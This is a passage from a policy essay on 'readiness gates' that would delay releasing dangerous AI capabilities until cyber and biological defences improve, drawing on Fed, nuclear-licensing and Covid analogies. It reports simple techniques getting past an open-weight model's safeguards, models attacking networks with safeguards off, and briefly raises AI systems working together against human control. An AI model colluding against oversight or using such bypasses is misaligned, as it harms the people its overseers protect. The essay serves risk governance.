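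The remaining option is overall judgement, which Tse and colleagues prefer because the dimensions of risk affect one another. Judgement can be combined with minimums if a regulator may block release because of something the indicators miss, even when every minimum is met, but may not allow release while any indicator falls short. This gives up some flexibility, mostly the kind that would help a developer rush a release.

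### Access that can end and weights that can't come back

A developer can withdraw access it provides through its own servers if defences get worse, so the gate needs a closing level as well as an opening one, and the closing level should be lower. If both were 80% and the measured share moved between 79% and 81% from month to month, the developer would have to keep switching the capability on and off. A gate that opens at 80% and closes at 70% avoids this. When the gate closes, the developer could block only the writing of working attacks, so that a hospital could still use the model for letters and appointments.

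Released weights have no closing level, so outside defences have to stay strong enough for as long as people use the weights. Users can also train away the model's refusals, so the developer can't rely on its safeguards to make up for a shortfall in those defences. Before weights are released, defences should therefore have stayed above the ordinary level, by a margin, for a sustained period.

Past falls in the indicator give a rough idea of how large the margin should be. In Verizon's data, the share of known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed fell by 12 percentage points in one year. A random sample of 385 servers adds an error of about four points when the true share is 80%. Together these give a margin of about 16 points, so if the gate for server access opens at 80%, the gate for weights should open at about 96%. Requiring that level for 12 months in a row would also stop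 a short burst of effort just before the measurement from opening the gate.

Some model weights hardly need a release rule. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, and withholding weights achieves little when equally capable ones are already free to download.

### Choices to settle beforehand

The body that measures defences should not also decide on a model's release, since a regulator under pressure to approve the model would be tempted to adjust the figures. Independent auditors could certify the figures, and a regulator could then check them against the release conditions. If no law requires this, a company could name an outside panel and publicly promise to accept its finding.

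The figures go out of date at different speeds. Patching can change within weeks, so a monthly scan seems reasonable. Auditors could repeat blind DNA orders every quarter, and sooner if new design tools appear. The model may also change, and Tse and colleagues would retest the affected parts whenever its training data, its tools or how people access it change materially. Each figure could simply have an expiry date, after which the rule would treat it as missing.

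Missing figures then need their own rule. The OECD handbook describes ways to estimate them, but quotes two statisticians who called the idea "both seductive and dangerous". Most of these methods assume that the gaps are unrelated to the missing values, but high earners are less likely to report their income, and a company that refuses an audit probably has something to hide. Suppose 150 of 200 DNA suppliers agree to a test and 135 pass. Leaving out the other 50 gives a pass rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%. A gate should use 67.5%, although somebody could then keep it shut by withholding data. This is another reason to prefer blind orders and internet scans, which need no one's consent.

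Without a maximum delay, a gate becomes a ban if nobody ever reaches its required level. But a maximum delay lets developers simply wait for release, which gives them less reason to pay for patching in the meantime. A middle course is to require a decision at the deadline instead of allowing automatic release. After, say, 12 months, a named official would have to either extend or lift the delay, and publish the reasons.

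The rule should let a developer appeal if it thinks the auditors made a mistake. Those who would bear the risk, such as a water company or a foreign government, should have the same right when a capability is about to be released. Server access can begin while an appeal is pending, because the developer can withdraw it later, but an appeal against the release of weights must be settled before they are released.

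### The Federal Reserve's 6.5%

An indicator's meaning can also change even when nobody has cheated and no data are missing. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012), the American central bank, said it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, subject to conditions about inflation. It said it would also consider other information. The threshold had much the same appeal as a readiness gate, because investors could watch the unemployment rate and work out what would happen without waiting for the Fed's next speech.

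The Fed and private forecasters expected unemployment to stay above 6.5% until at least the middle of 2015, but it fell below that level in April 2014. *Leaning Against the Data* (Doh, Gruber and Song, 2022) attributes part of the fall to people leaving the labour force. The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. If 8 of 100 workers are unemployed, the rate is 8%. If two of the eight stop looking, the rate falls to 6 out of 98, or 6.1%, although nobody has found a job.

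As unemployment approached 6.5%, Fed officials began to play down that figure. In November 2012 Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had suggested that unemployment of around 6.5% would justify higher interest rates if inflation stayed low. In February 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, he warned that not all falls in unemployment are alike. By then the Fed was already saying that interest rates would probably stay near zero "well past the time" unemployment dropped below 6.5%. In March the Federal Reserve (2014) removed the figure and promised to look at "a wide range of information". Its chair, Janet Yellen, told reporters that the committee had never considered unemployment a "sufficient statistic" for the labour market (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014).

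Opinions differ on how well the threshold worked. Yellen thought it had been useful and had served its purpose. Steil and Walker, in *Which Fed Guidance Should We Believe?*, called the experiment a flop. Amarnath and Joshi blame the choice of indicator and want a sturdier measure of employment. Doh and colleagues suggest that the threshold was "too precise" and that vaguer language might work better. They counted positive and negative words in officials' speeches and found that, once the threshold was in place, good news about unemployment no longer made the speeches clearly more positive. But their estimates for the two periods are so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance.

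Vaguer language would work poorly for a release gate, because a gate is supposed to restrict a developer that wants to release, whereas the Fed was trying to guide investors while keeping its own freedom to act. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when one is near. Amarnath and Joshi's remedy, a more robust indicator, fits better, though such an indicator can also fail.

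A patching gate could go wrong in the same way as the unemployment threshold. Suppose maintainers have fixed 70 of 100 serious flaws, then abandon projects containing 15 of the other 30. If the auditor drops abandoned projects from the list, the share fixed rises from 70% to 82% and passes an 80% gate, even though people still run the abandoned software. To catch this, the auditor should publish the total behind every percentage and investigate any sudden fall in that total before the gate can open.

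The Fed avoided worse trouble because its unemployment figure was a threshold and not a trigger, as its then chairman Ben Bernanke put it, according to PBS's *Bernanke vague on unemployment threshold for raising interest rates*. Crossing 6.5% ended a promise but didn't force the Fed to raise rates, which it first did in December 2015. If model weights had been released automatically at the equivalent moment, nobody could have recalled them. Meeting the numbers should therefore be necessary for a release but not sufficient.

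### A cyber gate and a biological gate

The two gates below illustrate how the parts fit together. Nobody has proposed them, and their levels are round numbers or come from the rough calculations above.

The cyber gate applies to a model that can turn newly issued patches into working attacks. It relies on the laboratory test described earlier, which measures the model's speed.

| Condition | Access through servers | Released weights |
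|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing servers already safe when the model's attack is ready | 80% | 96%, for 12 months in a row |
| The same share in the weakest critical sector, such as hospitals or water | 70% | 90%, for 12 months in a row |
| Serious flaws found by the model and fixed within 90 days | 80% of at least 200 | 95% of at least 200 |
| Gate closes | Any share 10 points below its level for two months | Not possible |

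A server counts as safe if it has a working patch or if a filter stops the attack in a test. Servers that disappear from the scan count as unsafe, and flaws in abandoned projects stay in the total. The share of code in memory-safe languages is not a condition for release, because it can be high while software with the old flaws that the model finds is still in use.

If about 88% of servers are exposed today, as Qualys's figures suggest, cutting that to 20% would reduce successful attacks unless the release multiplied attempts by more than 4.4. But if the model can write an attack within hours, access through servers might stay closed for years, and the forced decision after 12 months would matter a lot.

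The biological gate applies to a model that gives substantial help with designing or altering pathogens in general.

| Condition | Access through servers | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind orders, one to each of 200 DNA suppliers worldwide | At most four shipped | None shipped in two yearly rounds |
| Benchtop machines | Every model on sale refuses a test sequence | Older models still in use refuse it too |
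| Usable respirators for essential workers | 90 days, or as long as factories need to catch up if that is longer | The same, with funded contracts to replace expired stock |
| Unannounced drill | 90% of those workers supplied within 48 hours | The same, two years running |

If the 200 orders are treated as a random sample of such orders, suppliers can ship at most four of them for the result to support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Each supplier that shipped one would have to pass a retest before the gate opened, since an informed attacker would go straight to that supplier. Respirators have a separate minimum because someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to order DNA.

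For server access, the respirator conditions could apply to each country where the developer offers the model. Released weights reach every country, so the conditions would have to apply everywhere. A country that published no figures would count as having no respirators, which would probably block the release of weights permanently. A regulator unwilling to accept this would have to state publicly which countries it was excluding from the conditions.

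## Whether waiting for defences lowers risk

A gate can have honest indicators and a sensible rule and still make nobody safer. The case for waiting rests on five premises:

1. Defences improve during the wait, and they do so before another developer releases the same capability.
2. Defenders can make that improvement without the capability that the gate holds back.
3. Withholding the capability doesn't leave society unpractised at coping with it.
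4. People outside the company can't block the release for ever.
5. The rule holds when powerful people want it to give way.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 33% sure that all five are true. This slightly understates the case for waiting, because a wait can do some good even if a premise is only partly true. But each premise faces a serious objection, and some of the replies work only for biology or only for software.

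### How soon someone else releases it

A developer that waits can postpone the danger only until somebody else releases the same capability. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

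AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of about four months. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November, a lag of about seven months. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer tests of that kind. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

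The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on general ability. It compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to a model from December 2025 on general ability and to one from February 2026 on cyber ability. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, put Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index and estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.3.

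| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best since January | 4 on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

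All the models named in the table come from Chinese companies, so for now the lag of open-weight models and the lag of Chinese models are much the same thing. None of the estimates covers biological ability, and AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other fields.

An average lag also doesn't show whether a particular capability has spread. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models similar to Claude Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but its figures also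 make Mythos look less special.

GLM-5.3's lag behind the leading models ranged from nothing to more than half a year, depending on the test. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos was announced. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Yet GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known flaws on the CyberGym benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

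Closed competitors can be even quicker, though they at least keep control of their models. AISI names two models that made exceptionally large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

One capability that the cyber gate in the previous section would hold back may already be available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 took public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer could still justify withholding a model that does this faster or against many more programs.

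On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model tested for comparison, failed every time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, they will match both Astra models in 2027. However, AISI said in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in capability.

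### What can change in four to seven months

A share that rises by 5 percentage points a year gains 1.7 points in four months and 2.9 in seven. Some defences improve much faster, particularly where people have a definite list of things to repair.

| What is measured | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A share rising 5 points a year | +1.7 points | +2.9 points |
| Memory-safe share of all code, for the team described earlier that writes only new code in Rust | +3 points | +6 points |
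| One batch of flaws, at the best pace consistent with Anthropic's dashboard | 31% fixed | 47% fixed |
| One batch of flaws, if its owner fixes half the remainder every month | 94% fixed | 99% fixed |

The third row extends the earlier calculation that maintainers had fixed at most 39% of the flaws on Anthropic's May dashboard by November. If they kept fixing the same proportion of the remaining flaws every six months, they would reach 80% about a year and a half after the dashboard appeared. A well-staffed company repairing its own product could plausibly work as fast as the fourth row requires. Stockpiles can also grow quickly once factories are running, as the American stock of respirators did in the winter of 2020–21.

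At these speeds, a gate based on how well a whole society patches could stay closed for years. The cyber gate in the previous section requires 80% of servers to be safe when an attack is ready, and Qualys's data suggest that about 12% are today. If that share rose by 5 percentage points a year, closing the gap would take more than 13 years, but in 2025 the share fell.

The usual reply is that even a short wait is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a new model triples serious attempts from ten a year to 30, so successful attacks rise from four to 12 if defences stay the same. If a rival releases an equivalent model after four months, holding the new model back until then prevents about 2.7 successful attacks. Holding it back for a further eight months prevents no more, assuming that attackers use the rival's model instead.

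That benefit comes from the delay itself and would be the same if defenders did nothing. A lasting benefit requires defences to be better after four months than they would have been without the wait. Owners would have installed some patches in those months anyway, and might have installed more if they could have used the model. If the gate led defenders to stop an extra 1.7% of attacks, it would prevent one successful attack every two years. A campaign to fix the flaws the new model has already found could prevent far more, because a rival's model will probably find many of the same flaws.

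Waiting for defences plausibly lowers risk if release depends on a short list of urgent repairs, but the case is weak if it depends on national averages that change slowly. The benefit also depends on how people use the time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare waiting without preparing to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for about two years but ended in a wave of deaths because many old people were still unvaccinated. In a report on AI systems that do AI research, IFP proposes that "pacing" should mean moving staff and computing power from the riskiest work to other purposes, including society's resilience. Merely holding a model back doesn't redirect those resources.

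Withholding a model might also lengthen the lag, because competitors can't train imitations on its answers if they can't access it, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. An imitation may be cheaper to use than the original once it arrives. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices.

### Whether defenders need the model

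A release condition could be impossible to meet if hospitals and software maintainers can't reach the required level of defence without the new model, and the developer won't release it until they do.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made the argument behind this worry. He wrote in September, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the best reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Such models could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He also warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and said that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once one takes the stakes seriously. OpenAI sells these models, so the argument serves its commercial interests, though the warning does so less.

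Pachocki was writing about training, so his argument counts heavily against a gate on training but much less against a gate on public release. A developer can train a model and use it for defence without releasing it to the public.

Defenders need the best model more for some tasks than for others. Respirators work without it, and DNA suppliers can check who their customers are without it. Suppliers may need samples from new design tools to recognise AI-redesigned sequences, but a few specialists can produce those samples and update the screening software for everybody. The premise therefore looks fairly safe in biology, at least for the defences in the gate described earlier.

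In software, it is less safe to assume that defences can improve while a capable model is withheld. Finding an obscure flaw before an attacker does may require a model at least as good as the attacker's. Installing a patch doesn't require such a model, and much of the patching delay described earlier comes from overworked staff and untested updates. Toner discusses the hope that defenders with the newest model can always beat attackers with an older one, and thinks this will work to some extent in some cases.

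One case offers suggestive evidence for the other side. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The defenders got some use from a model that was already public and probably weaker than the ones attacking them. But it also helped that they could download it without asking anybody, which supporters of open release regard as the main lesson. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

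Staged access is the natural way out of the deadlock. AISI assumes it when describing a preparation period in which defenders use the best closed systems before attackers have anything similar. Companies disagree about how widely to grant access in the first stage. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast Anthropic's small group of partners with OpenAI's broader programme, which gives defenders different levels of access to a specialised cyber model depending on how well they qualify.

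Staged access disadvantages everyone left outside it. Project Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities tend to have old systems and few security staff, and firms in other countries may run software that no partner looks after. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that many such organisations have stayed safe partly because human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attackers would end that protection.

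People without early access still receive some of the benefit. If Microsoft uses an early model to repair Windows, a small clinic gets the repair with its next update. But that update won't fix the clinic's badly configured server or the booking system a local contractor wrote for it. Suppose half of the successful attacks on clinics exploit widely used products and half exploit local weaknesses. Even if the vetted partners prevented every attack on widely used products, clinics would still suffer half as many successful attacks as before, and more if attackers shifted their effort to local weaknesses.

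Giving the clinic a login wouldn't necessarily help it either, because someone there would have to supervise the tool and fit it into a service that can't stop. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest a better approach, citing an American government research programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. One of its teams is building digital copies of whole hospitals to test the tools in. A gate that relies on staged access should therefore measure the defences of the organisations left out, which is why the cyber gate sets a separate level for the weakest critical sector.

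Ee and Kraprayoon note that restricting access also makes a developer's claims about its model harder to verify. Outsiders who can't try the model have to trust the company's word that it is dangerous enough to withhold.

### Whether society gets out of practice

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that many proposed safety measures make the world more fragile because they try to keep a danger out altogether. If they fail, they fail suddenly, and society has had no chance to build an "immune system" by dealing with smaller versions of the problem. When weak models spread first, defences can grow along with the models. The danger would be much harder to deal with if society first met it in a very strong model.

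A gate could make defenders face several advances at once. Suppose developers improve a hacking ability by one step every four months. Without a gate, defenders face one step at a time, but if a gate stays shut for a year and then opens completely, they face three on the same day. Open-weight rivals would probably have released some of those steps in the meantime, which would make the jump smaller but would also mean the gate had not held much back.

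Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worries about rapid AI progress, replied that Narayanan was assuming both that defence wins if people keep building it up and that a clear warning will come in time if it doesn't. She doubted the first assumption partly because powerful AI systems might work together against human control, in which case defenders couldn't rely on some of them to restrain the others. Narayanan accepted that he held both assumptions. He thought that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured enough.

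He also said it might make sense to consider where to slow down if measurements showed the balance in cybersecurity shifting towards attackers as models improved. He saw no such evidence at the time, but the conversation took place before Mythos existed. The growing share of systems still unpatched when CISA lists a flaw suggests such a shift, although two years of data from one company's customers can't establish a trend. Narayanan would prefer regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the American research agency DARPA ended in 2016. These would measure the balance and give defenders practice without real victims.

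Arvind Narayanan's own account of how slowly technology spreads complicates the argument. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to absorb a technology like AI, and that safety-critical ones are especially slow. Hospitals have good reason to be careful, because one widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. But criminals don't have to wait for regulators or retrain staff. Cotra makes this point about harmful uses in general, and The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If both sides get access to each new model on the same day, the practice they gain with it may mostly benefit the attackers.

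Narayanan's objection is therefore strongest against a long wait followed by release all at once, and weak against a short wait with release in stages, starting with weaker versions.

Defenders can't practise this way against some biological harms. A small computer intrusion does limited damage and its victim can learn from it, but a contagious pathogen released in a small attack can still spread worldwide. Narayanan agrees that the world is in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which an AI model could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather screen synthesis materials and check customers' identities than pause AI, which he called one of the least effective remedies. When she pressed him about what to do until those protections were ready, he said "some version of a pause" could be justified if the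 evidence was compelling and open models weren't competitive with the best closed ones. Any wait is less valuable if that second condition isn't met.

Defenders can practise for a pandemic through blind DNA orders and timed drills without anyone releasing a dangerous model. A harder problem is that, as IFP suggests, some fields may favour attackers so strongly that nobody can develop or deploy defences in time. In such a field, a readiness gate would in effect be a ban, and its supporters would have to justify it as one.

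### The power station that needed a county's help

American nuclear regulators have tried something very like a readiness gate. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to require emergency preparedness as well as a safe reactor. From 1980, a new plant could get a full-power licence only if the NRC found "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. The plant needed workable plans, including evacuation plans, for the area within about ten miles. Police, schools and local officials, none of whom worked for the power company, would normally carry out those plans.

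The Long Island Lighting Company was then building the Shoreham nuclear plant in Suffolk County, New York. Long Island is narrow, and its main roads lead west towards New York City. In 1983 the county concluded that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and run the evacuation, but opponents argued that the company had no legal authority to do police work.

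The company finished the Shoreham plant and ran it at up to 5% of full power in tests, but never operated it commercially. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its rule so that it could judge a company's own emergency plan where local governments refused to take part in the planning. It would presume that officials would do their best in a real emergency and generally follow that plan. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in 1989. By then the company was settling with the state, and that year it agreed to give up the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion.

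Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire, had a similar dispute with neighbouring Massachusetts, which refused to make emergency plans for its towns near the plant. The changed rule removed this veto, and Seabrook received its licence in 1990 and went into commercial operation, but the change came too late for the other plant.

For a release gate, the important words in the original rule are "can and will". A county that could evacuate its residents but refused to plan for it affected the licence in the same way as one that couldn't evacuate them. The biological gate in the previous section has the same weakness, because any government could block the release of weights by not publishing respirator figures, whether out of real concern or to protect its own AI companies.

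The NRC stopped treating refusal as failure and instead estimated what would really happen. A gate's regulator could do the same. It could scan the internet and place blind DNA orders without any government's consent, and trade records might give a rough estimate of how many respirators a country has. Governments could then no longer block a release by staying silent. Where these methods fall short, the regulator would still have to decide once the maximum delay had passed.

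But Suffolk County may have been right about its roads. The NRC reasonably presumed that officials would help in an emergency, yet police will carry out a plan less well if they have never rehearsed it. A regulator that assumes cooperation it doesn't have can allow a release even though nobody is better protected. It would be safer to count only what auditors can observe, and to let outsiders delay a release only by producing evidence that a defence doesn't work.

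### The reopening criteria of April 2020

The NRC's rule was binding, and it kept an expensive plant from opening for years. The White House's criteria for lifting Covid-19 restrictions show what can happen to a gate that isn't. On 16 April 2020 it published guidelines under which states would reopen in three phases. Before the first phase, a state was supposed to have:

- a downward trajectory over 14 days in reports of flu-like and Covid-like illness;
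- a downward trajectory over 14 days in either confirmed cases or the share of tests that were positive;
- hospitals that could treat every patient without crisis measures, and a strong testing programme for health workers at risk.

States were supposed to meet the criteria again before each later phase, but governors decided whether to proceed, and the guidelines carried no penalty. The next day, President Trump tweeted calls to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, which all had restrictions in force.

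In early May the Associated Press found that in 17 states neither cases nor the share of positive tests had declined as required. At least ten of those states had begun to reopen or were about to. The New York Times, using its own method, found that cases, the share of positive tests, or both were rising in more than half of the states easing restrictions. Neither count covers every criterion, so more states probably reopened without meeting all of them.

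The counts differ partly because the guidelines never defined a "downward trajectory". States could also choose whether to measure the number of cases or the share of tests that were positive. Suppose a state finds 200 cases in 1,000 tests a day, and two weeks later finds 250 in 2,500. Cases have risen by a quarter, but the state passes because the share of positive tests has halved from 20% to 10%. Some of the extra cases may only reflect the extra testing. The criteria gave no way to tell, and a governor who wanted to reopen had no incentive to find out.

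Defenders of gates can fairly reply that this was advice and that a legal condition would have worked better. Shoreham partly supports this view, since the company could not simply start its reactor at full power. But the NRC loosened its rule while two finished or nearly finished plants were waiting for licences. Binding rules can also be loosened by amendment, and the change may even be an improvement.

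A partial remedy is to require public notice and an independent review before any relaxation of the release rule applies to a model that is already waiting. This would delay justified changes as well as unjustified ones. Tightening the rule for a waiting model should require the same procedure, because opponents could otherwise keep raising the required level of defence to prevent the model's release.

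Developers will probably find it hardest to keep waiting when a rival releases something similar. They will then argue that waiting has become pointless, and sometimes they will be right. In August 2026, a waiting developer could have cited CyberGym as evidence that GLM-5.3 had already overtaken leading American models, but Epoch AI's index later put it more than six months behind. The rule should therefore name in advance the test for whether a rival has caught up, and someone other than the waiting developer should run it.
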